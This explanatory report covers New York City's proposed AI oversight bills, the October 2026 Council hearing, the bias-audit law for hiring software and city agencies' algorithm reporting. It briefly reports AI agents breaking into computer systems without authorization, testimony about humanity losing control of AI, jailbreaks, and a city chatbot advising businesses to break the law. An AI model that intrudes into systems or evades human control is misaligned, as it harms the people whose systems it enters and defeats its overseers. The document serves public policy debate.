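# New York City's proposed AI oversight measures: transparency rules, independent audits and whistleblower protections

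## The bills before the City Council in autumn 2026

On September 25, 2026, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, unveiled ten bills on artificial intelligence (AI). The Speaker has a large say in which bills come to a vote. Under the lead bill, a company could not market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city until the system had passed third-party validation, an assessment by an outside body. The bill would also require a kill switch that lets a person shut the system down. Other bills would pay whistleblowers, make companies disclose more about their products and let New Yorkers sue over some harms. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) presented the package as a test of whether a city can do what Washington has not.

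### How a bill becomes a city law

After a Council member introduces a bill, it gets an "Intro" number and goes to a committee. The committee holds a public hearing, where city agencies, companies and residents testify. Most bills that advance past the hearing are amended. The sponsor, the Council's lawyers and the mayor's office negotiate the changes, and each amended version gets a letter, so Intro 926-A is the first revision of Intro 926. Members must have the final text for about a week before they vote.

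A bill needs 26 votes to pass. The mayor then has 30 days to sign or veto it, and if the mayor does neither, it becomes law. Thirty-four members, two thirds of the Council, can override a veto. An enacted bill gets a new number as a local law, and the agency in charge of it often has to write detailed rules before anyone can comply. A bill that never gets a vote lapses when the Council's session ends, which for the current session is in 2029. Any of the ten AI bills could change considerably before a vote, or never get one.

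Whom a bill regulates also matters. When the Council writes rules for AI that city agencies use, it acts much like an employer or a customer, telling its own departments what they may buy and how they must check it. Menin has sponsored such a bill before. Her Intro 926-A, part of the GUARD Act package that the New York City Council (2025) promoted in November 2025, would require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public.

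Rules for products that private companies sell are harder to impose, because a company can argue in court that the city lacks the power to regulate it or that state or federal law displaces the city's law (preemption). The main precedent in New York is Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, an independent test of whether a tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates. The 2026 package contains both kinds of rule and at least one bill that falls between them. That bill would require only companies with city contracts to report safety incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm or a danger of harm). The city would be regulating these companies through its own purchasing, where its legal authority is stronger.

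### From the summer's alarms to the package

Two developments in 2026 put AI safety on the Council's agenda. The first was a series of break-ins by AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little or no human direction at each step. Agents had entered computer systems without authorization, including those of several federal agencies, as Chen reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). The second came in September, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned publicly and warned about where the technology was heading. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed that AI development needs to slow down, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, according to Izaguirre's Associated Press report, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

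Menin's argument for a city response rests mostly on federal inaction. She told Gioino that she had taught a Columbia University course, "When Cities Take the Lead", on what cities should do when the federal government deregulates or fails to act, and that AI is perhaps one of the greatest examples. There is some support for her argument. The first federal AI bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, was introduced in 2017 but did not advance. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI that produced a roadmap but no bill. President Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September 2026 he signed an agreement under which, according to Izaguirre, companies take voluntary steps and largely police themselves. When the federal government has acted on AI law, it has mostly tried to stop states from passing their own laws.

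Menin, a regulatory lawyer and former commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces many of the city's rules on businesses, also told Gioino that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons while AI has very little regulation. The comparison is fair as a complaint about priorities, but weaker as a guide to what a city can do. A nail salon serves its customers at one address, where an inspector can visit. An AI model is much the same product everywhere, and the people who built it may all work outside the city. A condition of sale in New York would therefore either change the product for everybody or give the company a reason to withhold it from New Yorkers. Menin seems to want the first outcome, since Gioino writes that she does not mean the legislation to stay within the city limits.

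She responds to the concern that regulation will drive business away by saying that regulation and growth go together, because people will trust AI products more if someone has checked them. She wants New York to remain "the AI capital of the world".

By autumn 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had pushed through a state law, the RAISE Act, that sets reporting and transparency standards for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Opponents of the Council's package have emphasized that this law already exists.

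### The hearing of October 5

The Council took up the bills on October 5 as a Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 members sit as one committee. It had last done so in 2022. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city called it the first such hearing in the nation and the world. That description has to be read narrowly, since Congress has held hearings on AI for nearly a decade. In a September 28 notice on its website, the Council made the more modest claim that the companies would testify publicly under oath for the first time since the recent incident reports.

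The Council had invited five chief executives: Amodei, Altman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. None of them came. Four of the companies sent other people. Chen listed them before the hearing:

- Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities
- Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations
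- Alice Friend, Google's global director of AI and emergency tech policy
- Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation

SpaceXAI answered a subpoena, but a spokesperson for Menin said beforehand that the firm would probably not send anyone. The list also included three former insiders: Coxon, Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI).

The whistleblowers spoke first. Izaguirre reported that they described a reckless culture at companies racing to build technology they do not know how to control. Coxon, who had worked inside a leading lab, told members he thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI systems on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said that AI could have tremendous upsides. His testimony is evidence that at least some of the people who build these systems are frightened, but it does not establish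 how likely loss of control or extinction is.

Menin then asked each company to give a number for the worst-case risk. Dwyer said she did not know, and did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable." She said companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best".

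The exchange made headlines, but Dwyer's answer is more reasonable than it sounds. If even a 1% chance is too high, the exact figure does not change what a company should do. However, her standard leaves out who decides whether the case for control is strong enough. The company now decides, and the lead bill would give at least part of that decision to someone else.

Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, also testified that day. According to EPIC (2026), none of the four company representatives could confirm, when asked, that their company had liability insurance covering catastrophic risk. Policy staff may not know what their employer's insurance covers, so the answers do not prove that the companies lack this coverage. Insurance matters for the bill that would let residents sue, because after a very large disaster they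 could recover only as much as the defendant or its insurer could pay.

Otherwise the companies were conciliatory. Graham told members that Anthropic welcomes "smart regulation" and that state and local governments have a part in developing it. Company representatives were open to some of the Council's suggestions and stressed the good their products already do. The headline of a local reporter's article, *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (Edwards, 2026), accuses the executives of bringing up diseases to evade safety questions. Jumaane Williams, the city's Public Advocate, asked the companies to name "the one guardrail that you don't want to see happen". His office's press release, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026), gives the reasoning behind the question, that lawmakers should aim for whatever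 the companies would resist most, but records no answer.

### The ten bills

The fullest list of bill numbers is in written testimony from an opponent, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) cites Intros 2599 through 2606, 161 and 504. It clearly identifies Intro 2602 as the validation bill. It discusses six of the other numbers in pairs without specifying which bill is which, and gives no subject for Intros 2604, 2606 and 161. Three subjects are also left over, so if each bill has one subject, these three numbers match those subjects, but the order is unknown.

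| Subject | Number | What the bill would do | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and kill switch | 2602 | Make third-party validation a condition of putting an AI system on the market or into use in the city; require a human-operated kill switch | Chen, Tomkowitz |
| Disclosure | 2599 or 2603 | Require companies to disclose information about AI tools | Izaguirre, Tomkowitz |
| Chatbots | 2599 or 2603 | Set requirements for chatbots | Tomkowitz |
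| Right to sue | 2600 or 2605 | Let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards lead to jailbreaks and other malicious behavior | Chen, Tomkowitz |
| Whistleblower payments | 2600 or 2605 | Pay whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies | Chen, Tomkowitz |
| Incident reports | 2601 or 504 | Require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours | Chen, Tomkowitz |
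| Deepfakes | 2601 or 504 | Address harmful, deceptive deepfakes | Tomkowitz |
| Whistleblower protection | 2604, 2606 or 161 | Protect employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith | Tomkowitz |
| Emergency planning | 2604, 2606 or 161 | Have the city prepare for AI emergencies | Tomkowitz |
| Agency workforce reports | 2604, 2606 or 161 | Require agencies to report how AI affects their workforce | Chen |

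A jailbreak gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A private right of action is the right to sue without waiting for the government, and a bounty is the whistleblower's share of a fine. The protection bill concerns retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or any other punishment of a worker for making a report.

The table's descriptions come from press accounts and testimony, not the text of the bills. Chen and Tomkowitz do not name each bill's sponsor or the agency that would enforce it. Injured residents would enforce the right to sue through their own lawsuits. For the rest, Tomkowitz says only that the package mixes civil penalties, regulatory enforcement and potential criminal penalties. Menin's office expected officials at the hearing from DCWP, the Office of Emergency Management and the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the city's technology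 agency, which includes NYC Cyber Command. This hints that those agencies might handle enforcement.

The numbers from 2599 to 2606 are probably temporary. The Council numbers its bills in sequence, starting afresh each session. Intro 708 dates from February 24, and *NYC Council Introduction 919* (New York City Council, 2026), Council Member Julie Won's bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, dates from May 20. At that pace, the count would have reached roughly 1,240 by late September, about half as high as the package's numbers. The Council gives temporary file numbers to bills that a committee hears before their formal introduction. If these are such numbers, the bills will later appear under different Intro numbers.

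By the same reasoning, Intros 161 and 504 have ordinary numbers that date from no later than February 2026. At least two of the ten bills therefore predate the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, and Menin included them in a package she presented as a response to AI's new dangers.

Three of the bills are smaller and have drawn little argument. The emergency-planning bill concerns the city's own readiness and appears from the accounts to place no requirements on AI companies. Even the Chamber supports it in principle.

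The workforce bill would require city agencies to report how AI is affecting their staff. It would not stop an agency from replacing workers with software, but it could give the Council and the public data on those effects at one of the city's largest employers.

The deepfake bill deals with realistic fake images, audio or video of people. The Chamber objects to it less strongly than to most of the package. It supports action against harmful deceptive deepfakes but wants any requirement tailored to actual harm.

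The Chamber objects to the package as a whole, arguing that terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" are broad enough to cover routine business software, that companies would have to comply with standards that haven't been written yet, and that the RAISE Act may make some of the bills unnecessary. A business lobby can be expected to oppose new duties on business, but the Council could amend the bills to address the objection about unwritten standards, for instance by delaying enforcement until the standards exist.

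### The Public Advocate's report

The Public Advocate is an elected citywide watchdog who can introduce bills in the Council but cannot vote on them. On September 15, ten days before Menin's unveiling, Williams's office published a study, *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026). It sorts AI into traditional systems that predict from patterns in data, generative systems that produce text or images, and agentic systems that act with limited oversight. It argues that these categories do not capture risk, which is what matters for policy and which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The Chamber, on the other side of the debate, also wants the rules to be based on risk.

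The recommendations have more to do with personal data, public contracts and jobs than with catastrophe. According to BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance*, Williams wants the city to:

- require consent before anyone collects or discloses New Yorkers' personal and sensitive information
- have people notified when their information is used to train AI models
- adopt procurement standards written specifically for AI
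- provide workforce protections and AI-related training
- run public AI literacy programs

In his statement to the Council on October 5 Williams added that he wants closer oversight of the contracts the city signs with vendors.

Williams's proposals overlap somewhat with Menin's ten bills, mainly on city contractors and the workforce. But neither BKReader's summary nor his own mentions outside validation, a kill switch or bounties. His main proposal on data is already a separate bill. He introduced it in February, and the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 708* (2026) lists it as in committee. It would require companies to notify New Yorkers and get their consent before using their personal or sensitive information to train AI. Williams told the Council that much of the legislation before it was "common-sense", so he seems to regard the two agendas as compatible.

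### The mayor, and where the bills stand

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration has taken no reported position on the package as a whole. In July, before Menin unveiled the package, McDonough (2026) wrote in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that the mayor avoided AI personally and faced calls both to expand the city's use of new technology and to restrain it. Four officials were due at the October hearing: Samuel Levine, the DCWP commissioner; Sarah Milstein, a deputy commissioner at OTI; CJ Dixon, the head of NYC Cyber Command; and Benjamin Krakauer, first deputy commissioner of the Office of Emergency Management. Their agencies would probably have to carry out much of the package and would be natural participants in any negotiations over amendments.

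All ten bills had had their hearing by early December 2026, but public reports showed no vote on any of them, so they were apparently still pending. In testimony published on October 26, the Chamber treated all ten as proposals that the Council could narrow or drop.

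## The 2021 law requiring bias audits of hiring software

The City Council has ordered outside checks on private companies' AI once before. Local Law 144 bars employers from screening job applicants with certain kinds of software unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The law is much narrower than the pending bill to validate AI models in general. But the city has enforced it since 2023, which provides some evidence about who complies with such a mandate, how closely the city checks and how much the public learns.

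Laurie Cumbo, then a Council member, sponsored the bill, and the Council passed it on November 10, 2021. The mayor had certified that it needed immediate passage, which let members vote without having had the final text for the usual week, but he then neither signed nor vetoed it. DCWP had to write the detailed rules. It published one draft in September 2022 and, after comments from employers, software vendors, law firms and advocacy groups, another in December. The final rules came out in April 2023, and enforcement began on July 5, almost 20 months after the vote. This delay gives some support to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about unwritten standards, although the city put off enforcement until it had finished the rules.

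### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers any tool that uses machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies only when the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The law excludes spam filters, spreadsheets and calculators.

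Most of the trouble comes from the words "substantially assist". Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. The law applies to the first, which gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives an interview and a skills test 30% each. It does not apply to the second, which weights all three equally. The software and any bias in it could be identical, and nobody outside the two companies can see the weights.

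The law covers early screening. An employer that uses software only to decide which résumés a recruiter will read still needs an audit, but one that searches a database for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not yet applied. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to employers' questions, also explains that a tool is used "in the city" if the job is based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to such an office. Employers have to notify only city residents, so a commuter from New Jersey who applies for a job in Manhattan has no right to a notice.

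### What employers must do

An employer that uses such a tool must have it audited every year. The auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The employer must then post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, giving the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

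Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to ask for an alternative process or an accommodation. Employers can refuse the alternative unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. They can meet the notice requirement with a standing announcement on their website.

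The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, which puts the theoretical maximum at about $547,500 a year. The law does not make clear whether the city should count violations by tool, by job posting or by applicant, so the real maximum could be higher. Candidates cannot sue under the law over a missing audit or notice, but they keep their rights to sue under other laws.

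### The impact ratio

The audit's central number is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often*

Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the software advances 40 of the men and 24 of the women to an interview. The men's selection rate is 40/100, or 0.40, and the women's is 24/80, or 0.30. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

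Federal regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule". A lower ratio suggests disparate impact, in which a practice screens out one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio of 0.75 would justify a closer look but would not prove discrimination. If the software had passed two more women, their ratio would be 0.81. With so few applicants, a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap this large by chance about one time in six.

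Auditors have to calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women or Asian men. If the tool scores applicants instead of simply selecting them, auditors use each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. But if an employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants, two groups could have equal scoring rates while nearly everyone interviewed comes from one of them.

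A few people can change a small group's ratio a lot, so the auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's own example, which has 2,571 applicants, only Native American women fall below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.79, with 7 of 17 selected, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. They make up less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The summary would still have to list their number of applicants and selection rate, and a reader could work out the missing ratio from the selection rates.

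Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply fully with it. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", though it reminds them that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. The Council was relying on publicity to help applicants avoid employers with bad results and to make employers press vendors for fairer tools.

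### What 155 students found

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They checked 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers removed false matches and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

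| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers email after someone applies. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, and hiring software may be more or less common in retail or warehouse work.

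Even with these limits, 18 audits is a very low number for a city where hiring software is supposed to be widespread. However, it does not follow that the other 373 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer owed one. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer does not use a hiring tool.
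- It uses one but does not know about the law.
- It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to post it.
- It sends its notices by email or regular mail.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer's website looks the same whether the employer uses no hiring tool, which is legal, or is withholding a bad audit, which is not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that coverage matters most. They may well have been right, given how narrowly DCWP defined "substantially assist", but no one checks. One company had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

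The results in the posted audits look suspiciously good. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios. Only nine of the ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing business told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had also taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began. Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but that seems the most likely explanation, since the alternative is that auditors are wrong about the products they test.

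The students' experience also casts doubt on the idea that applicants would use the audits to choose employers. They clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. When they thought they had found an audit, they were right only 31% of the time, because large employers' websites are full of privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits that look similar. None of the 13 reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

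### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary for clients by the law firm DLA Piper.

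DCWP had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes these as problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. When DCWP decided whether a company had broken the law, it did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult OTI, which it could have asked for technical help.

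This comparison is better evidence about DCWP than about employers. The 17 were potential violations, which nobody has tested in a hearing. All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with posted audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The review therefore can't be used to estimate how many employers should have posted an audit but did not.

The auditors also tested the complaint system, because DCWP mostly waited for complaints before acting. They called 311, the city's hotline, with questions and complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that 3 of 12 calls were routed correctly and that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the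 failure rate precisely, but even a rate half as high would be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints.

Better phone routing would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants rejected by software without notice usually have no way of knowing that the employer used it, so more serious violations leave applicants with less to report.

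DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is reasonable, since the agency already enforces many other laws. But the lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because DCWP rarely looks for violations. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and more use of OTI's expertise. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors found.

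DCWP may have more power to investigate without a complaint than it has used. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, but the Comptroller's staff, as Timko and Schmidt report, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The text of the law seems to support the staff's reading, since it lets the city's lawyers bring an action to correct a violation and does not require a complaint first. But the law does not require employers to tell the city that they use a hiring tool, so DCWP has no list to start from.

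### Objections from employers and auditors

Employers mainly worry that an honest audit can be used against them. The law requires the same calculation that a federal investigator or a plaintiff's lawyer would make, and employers must publish the result. The fine for not publishing is small compared with the cost of a federal discrimination suit, and the chance of a fine has been low, so a company's lawyers could sensibly advise it to post nothing.

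Congress or a federal agency could answer this objection with a safe harbor, a promise that results published under the law will not expose an employer to liability. No federal body had offered one when Wright and colleagues wrote. A safe harbor would probably lead to more audits, but the people a biased tool had rejected would lose evidence or a legal claim. It would be easier to defend if it covered only employers that fix the problem within a set time.

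Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum permissible impact ratio, even if the exact figure has to be arbitrary. Employers can now publish evidence of severe bias and keep using the software, and a minimum would address this. By itself, though, it would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them. It would work better alongside another of their proposals, that employers file audits in a standard format in one public repository. If auditors had to file the reports directly, a client could not pay for an audit and then hide the results.

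The federal law on disparate impact has become less certain. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes that protection as one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for biased hiring software. Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of a bad audit to other laws, so weaker federal enforcement makes a published ratio matter less. It could also make employers less afraid to publish, though private lawsuits and the city's Human Rights Law would still give them reason for caution.

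Another objection is that the law regulates the wrong company. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the underlying model or its training data. Yet the law does not require vendors to have their tools audited. Part of the reply is legal, since a city can regulate employers within its borders much more easily than software developers based elsewhere. DCWP also tried to make audits easier by letting employers pool their data, so that one audit can serve many customers of the same vendor.

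Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them, because the results are averaged. Suppose two companies use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first selects 50 men and 50 women, and the second selects 50 men and 30 women. The second company's impact ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.8, which looks acceptable for both. DCWP does not require the companies in a pool to be hiring for similar jobs.

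Auditors complain more about how little the rules specify. In January 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the agency to clarify the audit requirements, in a letter collected in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The final rules specified the calculations, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, points out that auditors must still decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also leave out some of its past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

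The data can also be sparse. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and DCWP does not let auditors infer it from names or other clues. This avoids one source of error but leaves more people out of the calculation. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different ratios for the same tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify data requirements, data reliability and the range of groups covered as areas that need work. They sell software for complying with the law, so they have direct experience of these problems but also a commercial interest.

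DCWP defends its requirements as a minimum that leaves room for best practices to develop in a new field. Auditors are free to test for more, but an employer worried about lawsuits has little reason to pay for it, and the minimum leaves out age and disability. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, was with a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants, which a Local Law 144 audit could have missed.

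A ratio of 0.75 looks bad, but human recruiters might do worse, and employers do not have to publish figures for them. If a company drops its tool to avoid the law, algorithmic bias falls by definition, but discrimination could rise or fall. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to report on their human hiring process too. They still see some value in the current law because it forces at least some employers to measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them.

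Their most important proposal would stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law covers them. The law would apply to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or a ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Outsiders could then tell more easily which employers needed an audit. Employers would lose a reason to rely less on the software, because giving it less weight would no longer exempt them. That drawback seems acceptable, since nobody can verify the weights anyway.

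### What the city has done since

DCWP has changed more than the law has. Samuel Levine, its commissioner under Mayor Mamdani, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the mayor has expanded the agency's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division gives it more capacity for data-dependent investigations. These changes partly address the complaint about resources.

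It is less clear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring tools. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring software, but it gives at least as much attention to personalized prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Council has passed a ban on personalized pricing with DCWP's support, and the agency has proposed a rule on AI chatbots. At the end of September, Levine gave a speech setting out a strategy of enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's position against technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for that approach, but in August 2026 the agency's public page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement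 "will begin" in July 2023.

The Council passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) on December 18, 2025, with Menin among the sponsors, and the bill became law in January without the mayor's signature. It requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and daily work of city employees, and to include any feedback the employees have given. The law uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool but covers only the city's own workforce, so private employers' duties stay the same. The department must send its report to the mayor and the Speaker within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

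## The 2025 rules for AI used by city agencies

City agencies use AI to help make decisions about the public and their own staff. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses software to rank open child-abuse investigations by risk, then uses the ranking to choose which ones get an extra review. Oversight of these tools has come slowly, even though the Council has clear power over city agencies. In 2018 the city, under Mayor Bill de Blasio, convened a task force on automated decision systems. According to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, the group took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report. De Blasio then created a post for an officer to manage the city's algorithms. His successor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and passed its duties to OTI.

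### The yearly list of algorithmic tools

*Local Law 35 of 2022*, which the New York City Council passed in December 2021, requires every agency to report, by December 31 each year, the "algorithmic tools" it has used. These are tools that rely on machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or similar methods and help make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. The agency must give each tool's name and purpose, the data it analyzes, how the agency uses the results, what part any vendor played and, if known, when the agency started using it. OTI compiles the reports and sends them to the mayor and the Speaker by March 31.

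Agencies may withhold information if disclosing it would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation. The law has no penalty for an agency that reports late, incompletely or not at all.

The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 in 2024 and 31 in 2022. Nineteen of the 58 participating agencies reported at least one tool, including the health department with 17, the mayor's office with 12 and the police department with three. The other 39 reported none, among them the Housing Authority, the Department of Buildings and DCWP.

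Some of the growth may come from more agencies reporting their tools. OTI testified that it had worked with only 45 agencies on the 2023 list, according to *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024) from citymeetings.nyc, a site that transcribes and summarizes city meetings. The number of tools on the list is therefore a poor measure of how fast agencies are adopting AI.

The ACS entry shows how much the public learns. ACS can give an extra review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year. Its model, in use since May 2018, was trained on investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. About ten days into a new investigation, the model estimates the likelihood that ACS will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The cases with the highest scores go to the reviewers, who do not see the scores.

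The entry is fairly detailed, but it gives no error rate and does not compare results by race or neighborhood, since Local Law 35 does not require either. Route Fifty also reports that ACS has come under scrutiny for using a risk tool that considers neighborhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status. The entry lists only a family's history with the child-welfare system. ACS may have dropped those factors when it updated the model, or the description may be incomplete.

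Council members raised other gaps on October 28, 2024, when the Committee on Technology questioned Alex Foard, OTI's executive director of research and collaboration. citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024) summarizes the exchanges. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the committee, asked why agencies' reports differed from an earlier State Comptroller's audit, including on tools in the schools. She also asked what agencies meant by answering "NA", and why the police department's entries on facial recognition did not match what the public already knew.

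Agencies also seem to read the definition differently. OTI tells them to report a tool only if it uses the listed kinds of data analysis, helps make decisions about policies, and materially affects the public through those decisions. McDonough found that one agency and four mayoral offices had reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting social media posts, which hardly seem to qualify. If other agencies use ChatGPT this way and didn't report it, they may have followed the definition more closely. An agency with nothing on the list may have no such tools, may read the law more narrowly, or may have forgotten to report a tool. Outsiders can't tell which, and they face much the same problem when an employer has posted no bias audit.

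### The MyCity chatbot

Under Mayor Adams, the city offered business owners an AI chatbot, MyCity, which sometimes advised them to break the law. At the October 2024 hearing, Council Member Erik Bottcher asked OTI how accurate the chatbot was and how the city had tested it. The city still had the chatbot in late January 2026, when Mayor Mamdani, explaining a $12 billion budget gap, cited its $500,000 cost as an example of his predecessor's waste. He called it "functionally unusable" and then got rid of it, McDonough reports.

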